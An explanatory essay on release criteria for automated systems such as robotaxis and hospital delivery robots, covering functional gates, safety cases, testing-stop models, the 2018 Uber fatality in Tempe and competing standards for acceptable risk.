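# Release criteria for automated systems: functional performance and safety assurance

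## What a release decision is and what its two kinds of criteria test

An automated system is a machine or program that does a job with little or no human control, such as a driverless taxi, software that looks for tumours in scans, or a chatbot that answers customers. The release decision is the decision that such a system is ready for use. The conditions it must meet first are its release criteria, which come in two kinds. A functional criterion measures how well the system does its intended job. A safety criterion concerns the harm the system could cause, including harm it causes while working exactly as intended. For example, a taxi company might set a functional criterion that 98 of every 100 rides end at the right address, and a safety criterion that the car give way to a fire engine with its siren on.

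The two are related, but standards writers have long wanted to keep them apart. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for these writers, asks them to distinguish the role of quality from the role of safety. It adds that a standard may still need quality requirements, because a badly made product will not meet its safety requirements consistently.

Suppose a hospital plans to have 40 robots carry medicines, meals and linen to its wards, making 800 trips a day, or 292,000 a year. The manufacturer is the developer, the company that builds the system, and the hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts it into use. One company can be both. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, develops its driving system and runs the fleet.

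### What the decision covers

The statement "the robots are ready" is too vague to approve unless it specifies which version, which wards and how many robots. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, specifies the equivalent details. Each review covers one configuration of hardware and software for one kind of service, along with the driving conditions in scope, the cities and the size of the deployment. A change to any of these therefore calls for a new decision, though it may be a small one.

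The version is the easiest of them to overlook. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was investigating Waymo because its robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses. Waymo had already sent out a software update and recalled 3,067 vehicles to deal with the problem. A repair is a new version, and the engineers' intention to remove a fault is weak evidence that they removed it.

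The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and uses for which the deployer releases the system. In driving, it is usually called the "operational design domain". Software that is safe in one domain may be unsafe in another. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson gives the example of navigation software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket. When engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, the rocket exploded and a satellite was lost. For the hospital's robot, an adult ward by day and a children's ward by night may differ as much as the two rockets did.

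A small risk per trip adds up across a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot injures someone once in 100,000 trips. A single robot making 20 trips a day would injure someone about once in fourteen years, so the hospital might never see an injury. Forty robots making trips at the same rate would injure about three people a year.

An overall rate also may not show who those people are. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) looks at 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department said robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Eleven of them happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the heaviest loads of emergency calls in the country. The people in the hospital corridors include visitors and patients using walking frames, none of whom agreed to share the space with robots.

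### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in narrow senses. ISO/IEC defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Koopman and Widen show that ISO 26262, a central safety standard for road vehicles, counts only harm to persons, while UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, also includes harm to property, animals and the environment. In the hospital, both standards would count a broken hip as harm, but only UL 4600 would count a smashed glass door.

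A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are at their worst. This definition follows Leveson's, which *From Silos to Systems* (2024) sets out for teams who build AI systems. For example, Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 after some of its robotaxis drove past signs that closed a ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the recall covered almost 4,000 vehicles and that the incidents happened in San Francisco and Phoenix. A robotaxi moving through a closed construction zone is a hazard whether or not anyone is working there. The developer cannot control where the road crew stands, but it can control whether the car enters and count how often it does so before anyone gets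 hurt.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A robot that brushes a sleeve every week may therefore pose less risk than one that breaks a hip every few years. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Even if the hospital's robots slow sharply at every doorway and stop at the lightest touch, a child could still be hurt by running into one from behind.

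Some risk always remains, so "safe" cannot mean free of risk. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they advise against using "safety" as an adjective, recommending "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". The vehicle standards use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning that no risk remains that society would judge unacceptable. Regulation has adopted the same phrase. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to demonstrate that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Deciding which risks are unreasonable is a separate and harder question.

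Someone also has to show that the system is on the right side of that line, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600, or UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case but lets the developer choose its own design process. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* reported in April 2025 that the trucking company Aurora would not run driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston until it had finished its safety case, which was 99% complete at the end of January. That figure measures how much of the argument the company had finished, not the probability that the truck is safe, and the remaining 1% could be critical to the argument.

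### A trap in the word "functional"

In engineering standards, "functional safety" refers to a branch of safety work, not to how well a product performs its function. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety vocabulary in Chinese and English, describes IEC 61508 as covering the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems in general, and ISO 26262 as extending the idea to road vehicles. In a car, functional safety concerns harm from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software bug that locks the brakes. A robotaxi could satisfy every clause of ISO 26262 and still be too slow and too bad at navigation to be useful to its passengers.

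Functional safety also does not cover all of safety. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 assumes, without stating it, that a system which perfectly carries out its design intent will be safe. A companion standard, ISO 21448, exists because that assumption fails. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that occurs when nothing has broken, because the designers left a situation out of the requirements or because the sensors' range is too short. So a claim that a product "meets functional safety" does not show that it meets either kind of release criterion.

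### Passing one kind and failing the other

A system can do what its designers wanted and still fail on safety. Koopman and Widen describe a driving system that its makers programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. NHTSA treated the behaviour as a safety defect, and a recall followed. No functional test would have caught this, because the car was behaving as designed. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably while polluting the surrounding area. She argues more generally that such systems have both a mission and constraints on how they may achieve it, and that success at the mission does not show that the constraints are met.

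Two papers on AI apply the argument to learned models. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) stresses that accidents can happen even when every component meets its functional specification, because the harm comes from how the parts interact. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes the converse point that many technologies work safely with unreliable parts, as long as the system around them keeps a bad output from becoming a hazard. Both papers rely on Leveson, so they extend her view more than they independently confirm it. Their reasoning is still sound, and the stop-sign case supports it.

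Conversely, a system can be safe but fail to do its job. A car that never leaves the garage hurts nobody but provides no transport. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) similarly notes that a crashed software system has minimal reliability and maximal safety.

That holds in a garage, but much less well on a street. Many of the robotaxis that got in the way of San Francisco's emergency crews had stopped because they met a situation they could not handle. No one definitively traced an injury to these incidents, but a fire engine that cannot get past puts the people in the fire at risk. Moving can also be the wrong response. In another of Koopman and Widen's cases, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped and lost track of the person. It then did what a careful driver normally does after a crash and pulled over to the side of the road,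 with the pedestrian underneath.

Whether a criterion is functional or safety-related therefore depends on the question it is used to answer, not on the quantity measured. For example, a robotaxi stuck in a lane has failed its passenger, which is a functional matter, and has become an obstacle, which is a safety matter. Waymo's release review sets target rates for improper stops and strandings, and Favarò and colleagues list these among the safety criteria.

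### Why learned systems make it harder

Testing compares a system's behaviour with its requirements, so a system can pass its tests and still be dangerous if a requirement is wrong or missing. Leveson writes that, of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has looked at, none came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is one expert's experience rather than a survey, but it suggests that the requirements are the weak point. With machine learning, much of what the system is required to do was never written down.

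Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. People can recognise pedestrians, but nobody can write rules that cover the wheelchair user, the child in a dinosaur costume and the worker half inside a manhole. Developers train a model on examples because they lack these rules. The examples cannot replace a specification, because a specification must cover every possible input, while a training set covers only the inputs it contains, and dangerous situations tend to be rare in it. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the checking methods that ISO 26262 recommends for software and found that only about half of them, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each, could still apply without a specification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes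 a "specification bottleneck", with the safety requirements for such systems scattered over regulations, incident reports and unspoken expectations.

Learned systems are also hard to predict on inputs unlike their training data. In an example from Koopman and Widen, a system whose training data included too few people in yellow clothes may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

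Robotics offers some measurements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) took robot-control models that succeeded on about 95% of simulated handling tasks and made modest changes to the scene, such as moving the camera. Success fell below 30% in some conditions. The models also tended to ignore their instructions completely, so the high scores had not shown that they understood what anyone asked of them. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, then ran six newer models through the same kind of changes. Three of the six met the study's strictest standard of evidence:

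| Tasks completed in simulation | Standard scene | Camera moved | Robot altered | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 96.8% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 94.9% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 94.2% |

The three models perform almost equally well on the standard scene. But GR00T-N1.7 does worst when the robot changes and FastWAM when the camera moves, while changes in lighting have little effect on any of them. The functional score did not reveal these effects. The tests simulate robots handling objects, where a failure such as a dropped cup does not injure anyone, so the results don't directly measure harm. They do undermine the inference that a system that worked in testing will work on the ward.

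### The hospital's trial

The hospital has now run a trial. Its robots made 5,000 trips and completed 99.4% of them, and nobody was hurt.

The functional result looks good, but the robots did not complete 30 trips. At 800 trips a day, the same rate would mean nearly five uncompleted trips daily, or about 1,750 a year. The percentage does not distinguish robots carrying blankets from robots carrying heart medicine, or those that stopped in an alcove from those that stopped across a fire door. The safety count is zero, but the trial was equal to little more than six days of full service, and it takes statistics to work out how much that zero can prove. The manufacturer wants to know whether the robots may start work, but the hospital has no list of hazards yet, and nobody has said how much risk to patients would be acceptable.

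## Releasing on functional performance

A functional gate is a rule that allows a product to launch once its performance reaches a figure set in advance. If the hospital's contract requires its robots to complete 99% of their trips, they pass, because they completed 99.4% in the trial. If this were the only criterion, the hospital could start using them tomorrow.

### How a functional gate works

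Before testing starts, the team picks a few measures and sets a threshold for each. Common choices are the share of planned features that work, the share of tests passed, the average score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), the number of missions completed, the distance a vehicle covers between human takeovers, and the number of known bugs still open. The hospital's gate might require all 12 planned features, a pass on 98% of 2,000 tests, 99% of trips completed and no more than 20 open bugs. At the release meeting, the team compares the four results with these thresholds. If 23 bugs are still open, the engineers fix three and return for another review.

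Like the trial's completion rate, the pass mark gives every failure equal weight. The 40 failures it allows could involve the colour of a status light or whether the robot stops for a person lying on the floor. Many teams therefore rank bugs by severity and refuse to launch while a serious one is open, but this helps only with bugs that somebody has already found.

For self-driving cars, the best-known functional measure is how often the human supervisor takes over, an event the industry calls a disengagement or an intervention. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes an internal Uber report for one week of March 2017. Uber tracked all interventions, "critical" interventions that prevented a likely collision, and "bad experiences", in which the car braked too hard, jerked or did something else that might have startled a passenger. On a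 loop at Arizona State University, the cars averaged 1.3 miles per intervention and 7 miles per bad experience, and covered 449 miles without a critical intervention. A year later, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention, according to Dailymotion's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, a video caption that cites company documents.

Regulators use such gates too. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that, under rules California approved in April 2026, the developer of a driverless car must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles in each phase. The rules also set other conditions, but mileage is the easiest to check.

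### The case for a functional gate

A functional gate is cheap and fast. A computer can run thousands of tests overnight on every new version, and two reviewers reading the results will get the same number. A search for hazards may take specialists weeks, and they may still disagree at the end. A threshold the team set in advance is also harder for an impatient manager to dismiss.

Good functional performance is enough to justify releasing many products. Suppose a new version of a photo app labels some dogs as cats. Users notice and complain, and the company restores the old version the next day. Another month of testing would have been worse for everyone than the mistake was. Releasing on functional performance works here because the errors are mild, visible and easy to undo. The same is true of a hospital robot that takes blankets to the wrong ward, but not of one that takes heart medicine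 to the wrong patient, because nobody can take back a swallowed dose.

Functional measures are useful even where safety matters most. Motional, a developer of driverless cars, collects feedback on comfort from its test riders and expects comfort to increase adoption.

### When to stop testing

Testing rarely finds every fault, so a team needs a rule for when to stop. Okumoto and Goel proposed a classic one in 1980, under which the team stops when another day of testing would cost more than it saves.

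Their model starts with software that contains an expected number of faults, *a*. Testers find many at first and fewer later, because fewer remain. The expected number found by day *T* is

a(1 − e^(−bT))

where *b* measures how quickly testing finds the remaining faults. The number found per day is therefore ab·e^(−bT), which shrinks as testing goes on. Fixing a fault costs c1 before release and a larger amount, c2, after it. A day of testing costs c3. The total expected cost of releasing on day *T* is

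C(T) = c1·a(1 − e^(−bT)) + c2·a·e^(−bT) + c3·T

One more day of testing catches about ab·e^(−bT) faults before release, and catching each one early saves c2 − c1. The extra day is worthwhile as long as the total saving exceeds its cost, c3, so testing should stop when the number of faults found per day falls to c3/(c2 − c1).

For example, a product might have 100 expected faults and b = 0.05, so that testers find about 5% of the remaining faults each day. A fix costs 1 unit before release and 6 after, and a day of testing costs 10. The threshold is 10/(6 − 1), or 2 faults a day. Testers start at 5 faults a day and reach 2 on day 18, when they have found about 60. The other 40 remain in the product at release, because finding them in the laboratory would cost more than repairing them in the field.

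Now suppose one fault in 100 injures somebody, and the company values each injury at 10,000 units. This adds 100 units to the average cost of a fault left in the product, so c2 rises from 6 to 106.

| | Harm left out | Harm included |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fault after release | 6 | 106 |
| Faults found per day when testing stops | 2 | 0.095 |
| Release | Day 18 | Day 79 |
| Faults remaining | About 40 | About 2 |
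| Chance that a dangerous fault remains | 33% | 2% |

The software and testers are the same in both columns, so the extra 61 days come entirely from including the cost of harm, which the first calculation leaves out. With that cost included, a release on day 18 has an expected cost of about 4,500 units, compared with about 1,100 for day 79. A company that looks only at its own repair bills can still do the first calculation correctly, because the injured person bears the cost of harm.

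The model still has limitations when it includes a price for harm. It assumes that testers find dangerous faults as readily as harmless ones. If a fault appears only in an unusual situation, and testers find it a tenth as fast, then *b* for that fault is 0.005, and the chance that it is still in the product after 79 days is two in three. The model also accounts for worse harm only by adding more of the same testing. In this example, each tenfold increase in a large injury cost adds about 46 days.

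Later versions of the model add conditions. *Cost-Reliability Optimal Release Policies for Software Systems* (Yamada and Osaki, 1985) requires the release date to meet a reliability target as well as keep costs down. In the example above, requiring a 99% chance of no failure on the first day of use would delay release to day 124, whatever the costs. *Determination of Optimal Software Release Time Based on Number of Errors* (Yoo, Lee and Park, 2011) separates major errors from minor ones and requires testing to continue until the team has found and fixed a set number of major ones. Both are improvements, but these rules also miss faults that never turn up in testing.

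### How functional measures mislead

Averages hide rare, severe events. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, describes a university project whose car drove 2,800 miles to San Diego in 1995 with no hands on the wheel for 98% of the way. He estimates that the industry has since spent perhaps $100 billion on the other 2%. He also puts human drivers at about one death per 100 million miles. California's 50,000 miles is one two-thousandth of that distance, so a car could complete it without a crash and still be far deadlier than a human driver.

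Pass rates have the same weakness unless the scoring treats some failures differently from others. In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020) propose such scoring for simulated driving tests. If the car causes a collision while everyone else is behaving reasonably, the whole system fails, however many other tests it passed. For crashes that even a good driver couldn't avoid, such as those caused by another car swerving across the road, the scheme records how severe each outcome is and how often it occurs over many tests. They also caution that a system may get through a single test without failing and still not have performed acceptably.

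Test conditions are often easier than real ones. In October 2016 Otto, Uber's self-driving truck division, delivered a load of beer over 120 miles of Colorado highway while the driver sat in the sleeping berth. The company had practised on that route for a month and had just completed five consecutive runs, totalling 625 miles, without an intervention. State troopers escorted the truck during the delivery. Steven Shladover, who chaired a national committee on vehicle automation, told Anand that this testing was no evidence of safety. He said crashes happen when another driver does something stupid, and a few hundred hours of driving will not include enough of those mistakes. Other drivers presumably make fewer of them near a police escort.

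A measure can also improve without any improvement in the system, especially once people's jobs depend on the measure. Takeovers per mile are easy to distort because a human supervisor decides when to take over. In the Center for Auto Safety interview *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman describes what happens if a company wants good statistics and tells supervisors to intervene only when they must. Takeovers per mile fall, but the test becomes more dangerous because supervisors have to let the car do dangerous things, and by the time they are sure it will not recover, it may be too late.

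The number of takeovers also depends on what a company chooses to count. Waymo reported 124 takeovers in 636,000 miles in California in the year to November 2016, while Uber's Arizona cars needed about one per mile. Uber's cars were probably much worse, but the gap doesn't fairly measure how much, because Waymo left out many thousands of routine disengagements and Uber said its count could include drivers taking back control near the end of a trip.

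California has now stopped using disengagements as a measure. Its Department of Motor Vehicles was still publishing annual disengagement reports in February 2026, when it announced that test vehicles had covered more than 9 million miles in a year (California DMV, 2026). Two months later it changed the rules, explaining that companies had been over-reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. Developers must now report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). These are closer to actual hazards, but a developer can reduce hard braking in a bad way too, by making the car brake for fewer things.

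Templeton (2018) explains in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* why engineers are tempted to make a car brake less readily. A car's sensors often pick up something ambiguous, such as a shape that could be a pedestrian or a swirl of leaves. If the car brakes every time, passengers will hate it. If the engineers make it wait for stronger evidence, the ride gets smoother at once, but the car becomes more likely to miss a real person. A count of bad experiences quickly reflects the smoother ride, because false alarms happen on many rides, but it may never reflect the added danger, because pedestrians in the middle of the road are rare.

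Smooth driving also matters for safety, because a car that brakes hard for no reason risks being hit from behind. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This does not prove that sudden braking was the cause, but it gives engineers reason to worry about false alarms.

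### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Although this was a test rather than a commercial launch, Uber had made a release decision when it put one version of its software on public roads, by day and night, at up to 45 miles an hour, with one operator in the driver's seat to catch its mistakes.

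The fullest account of the collision is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her until impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

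| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
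| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changing labels mattered because the software was designed to stop using the record of an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. Without that record it could not detect that she was moving, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, but she was walking across it.

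A correct label might not have saved her either. The software did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Yet people at Uber knew that jaywalkers were common. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company's training course used motorised dummies to imitate them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which had exposed the hazard, but Uber had not required them to handle it safely before they could use the road.

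The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour. Uber had programmed it to delay its response by one second whenever avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to act, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

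Uber had also disabled the Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

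That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and operator supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

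The operator's failure was foreseeable. People are very bad at watching for the rare mistakes of a machine that usually works, and they get worse as the machine gets better. Uber had direct evidence of the problem, since it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018. It had cameras in the cars but rarely checked the footage. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator in the crash had received a performance award in late 2017 for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed video of that operator at work.

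Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. Most of the decisions that led to the crash had a reason, but they were dangerous in combination, because the braking delay relied on an alert operator while Uber was removing the second operator and hardly checking on the remaining one. A safety manager's job would have included looking at those decisions together.

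Press reports suggest that Uber was closely tracking functional measures at the time. According to CityLab (2018), its test fleet had driven two million miles by December 2017 and was adding the next million even faster. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email in which Robbie Miller, then a manager at Uber, warned senior colleagues about frequent accidents. Smart Cities Dive reports that Miller thought Uber could cut its test fleet by as much as 85% and still collect the safety data it needed. If he was right, most of those miles exposed the public to risk without giving Uber safety data it needed.

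Templeton discusses a Business Insider article in which Uber insiders said that managers wanted a smoother ride for a demonstration to the new chief executive, with no more than one obvious mistake per demo. Templeton takes this to be why the team held back the emergency braking. The claim is second-hand and anonymously sourced, so it is much weaker evidence than the documents that show Uber counting bad experiences. Uber said it wanted to avoid false alarms and, in the words of Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Both accounts could be true, since false alarms would spoil a demonstration, but nobody has shown that a quota for bad experiences led to the braking delay.

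Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It changed the software to keep an object's past path when the label changed, to account for jaywalkers, and to brake immediately even if braking could only make a crash less severe. It also turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on, returned to two operators per car and set up a safety department separate from the development team. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and missed Herzberg. When testing resumed in December 2018, the cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. Uber told NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the braking delay. That is encouraging, but a car at 25 miles an hour has much more time to interpret sensor data than a car at 45, so it does not show whether Uber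 could have had both caution and a smooth ride at the speed it drove in Tempe.

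## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

An acceptance criterion is a level of risk or a condition that a system must meet to count as safe enough. The hospital still needs one, because it cannot derive one from its trial figures. One injury a year might be an improvement on having porters push heavy trolleys, or it might be an injury that a cheap bumper would have prevented. Courts, engineers and regulators have developed several criteria for such cases, and a system can meet one and fail another.

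### Absence of unreasonable risk

The term "unreasonable risk" entered American vehicle regulation with the safety law of 1966. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) quotes the ISO 26262 definition of the term, which refers to "valid societal moral concepts" but leaves engineers to find out what those are.

American law makes the phrase more concrete with a list of factors. According to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), these include the usefulness of the product, people's exposure to the risk, the severity and likelihood of the harm, and whether a safer design is feasible. In practice, NHTSA applies the test to one feature at a time, usually after complaints or injuries, and seeks a recall.

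This approach works well for removing identifiable defects, such as the programmed rolling stop, even from a car with an excellent overall record, but it is a poor way to judge the car as a whole. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the most dangerous model on the road passes if nobody can find a specific fault in it. He imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Its roads would probably be more dangerous than today's, but there might be no defect to recall.

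UN and EU rules also refer to unreasonable risk, but they test for it differently from American rules. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UN and EU rules treat risk as unreasonable when its overall level is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". A developer that has fixed every known defect could therefore pass the American test and fail the UN and EU test.

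### Comparisons with human drivers

Positive risk balance is the requirement that an automated system cause no more harm overall than the human activity it replaces. The idea became influential through *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission that Germany's transport minister had appointed. The commission wrote that licensing an automated system is not justifiable unless it promises less harm than human driving. If it does, the commission did not think that risks which technology cannot remove should keep it off the road.

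The criterion is easy to explain and directly concerns people's lives. But it leaves open which human drivers to use for comparison (measuring them fairly is a large job) and how much safer the system has to be. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues in which a system four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, while broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. German law does not settle the matter either. Nolte and colleagues found that one passage of the implementing regulation requires automated vehicles to add no significant danger beyond the usual local risk, while another requires them to be safer than human-driven ones. Other passages, read literally, forbid any danger to life, which no vehicle could satisfy.

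British law sets a more demanding standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law has long applied this standard to people, who commit careless driving if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver.

A careful and competent driver can be much safer than the average driver. Suppose drunk and reckless drivers cover 10% of the miles and cause 40% of the deaths. The remaining drivers would then cause one-third fewer deaths per mile than average. A system 10% safer than the average driver would still kill 35% more people per mile than these careful drivers. The British standard can also be applied to a single event, because a court can ask what a careful driver would have done. However, crash statistics do not identify careful and competent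 drivers, so somebody has to model such a driver using assumptions.

### Criteria from factories and railways

Other industries faced this problem long before carmakers did. British safety law requires employers to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about the death of a miner, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose padded bumpers for the hospital's robots cost $8,000 in total and prevent an injury every two years. The hospital would have to fit them even if its robots were already safer than porters, but it would not have to spend $20 million widening the corridors for the same benefit.

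Even after a system has passed every other test, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires further risk reduction unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The result depends on the value somebody puts on an injury and on what counts as "grossly". A very dangerous system could also pass if its risks were expensive to reduce. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore adds an upper limit on risk, which for members of the public is normally a one in 10,000 chance of death per year.

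*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) mentions two further criteria, both from European railways. The French rule, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. A new metro line, for example, must be at least as safe as a comparable line already in service. The rule keeps overall safety from declining and gives engineers a real system to measure. But it is not much help with a technology that has no predecessor, and because it compares overall safety, engineers can offset a new danger on the platform by making the tunnel safer.

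The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15. Railway engineers traditionally put this at two deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new technology may add no more than a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year. If 2,000 people are in the hospital at any time, its robots may cause at most one death in 50 years. The rule limits the risk to each person and can be applied without an existing system for comparison. However, it can still allow many deaths in a large population, such as 800 a year in a country of 80 million.

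### Fixed numbers

A regulator can also name a figure. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

A fixed number is hard to reinterpret after a bad result, but its meaning depends heavily on the unit. The EU's hourly figure works out at one death per 300 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour, but one per 150 million at 15 miles an hour. Koopman and Widen put traffic deaths at about one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. A slow city taxi could therefore meet the EU figure while causing more deaths per mile than ordinary British traffic. The figure also doesn't take into account who dies.

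### The argument for launching early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, argue that even a small advantage over human drivers is worth having soon. RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, their 2017 report, compares a policy of allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average driver with a policy of waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out one pair of scenarios:

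| | Launch early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) | By 2035 | 2040 |
| Automated share of miles reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Launching early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them.

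That unanimity is less impressive than it sounds because the results depend on assumptions about how quickly the cars will improve and how quickly people will buy them. RAND explains that users supply these assumptions and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The early-launch scenario assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, that they keep improving as they cover more miles, and that people continue to buy them despite crashes.

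Human drivers were responsible for about 37,000 deaths on American roads in 2016. By a rough estimate, automated cars that covered 5% of the miles and were 10% safer would save 185 lives a year (37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10). At 80% of the miles and 90% safer, they would save 26,640 a year. Almost all of the benefit comes from the later fleet, so the main reason to launch early is to bring that fleet forward. If waiting delays everything by one year, about 26,640 more people would die by the end of the period. If these assumptions hold, that is a strong reason not to wait for perfection.

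### Replies to the early-launch argument

One reply is that early release is unfair to present victims. A pedestrian killed by an immature car this year does not benefit from the lives it helps to save in 2060. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. The objection is strongest against the more extreme argument that companies may release cars that are still less safe than human drivers because the cars will learn. Kalra and Groves do not need that argument, since their cars reduce deaths from the first day. But it is very hard to know on the first day that a car is 10% safer, and a company that is wrong about this may unintentionally release cars that are less safe than human drivers, as the extreme argument would allow.

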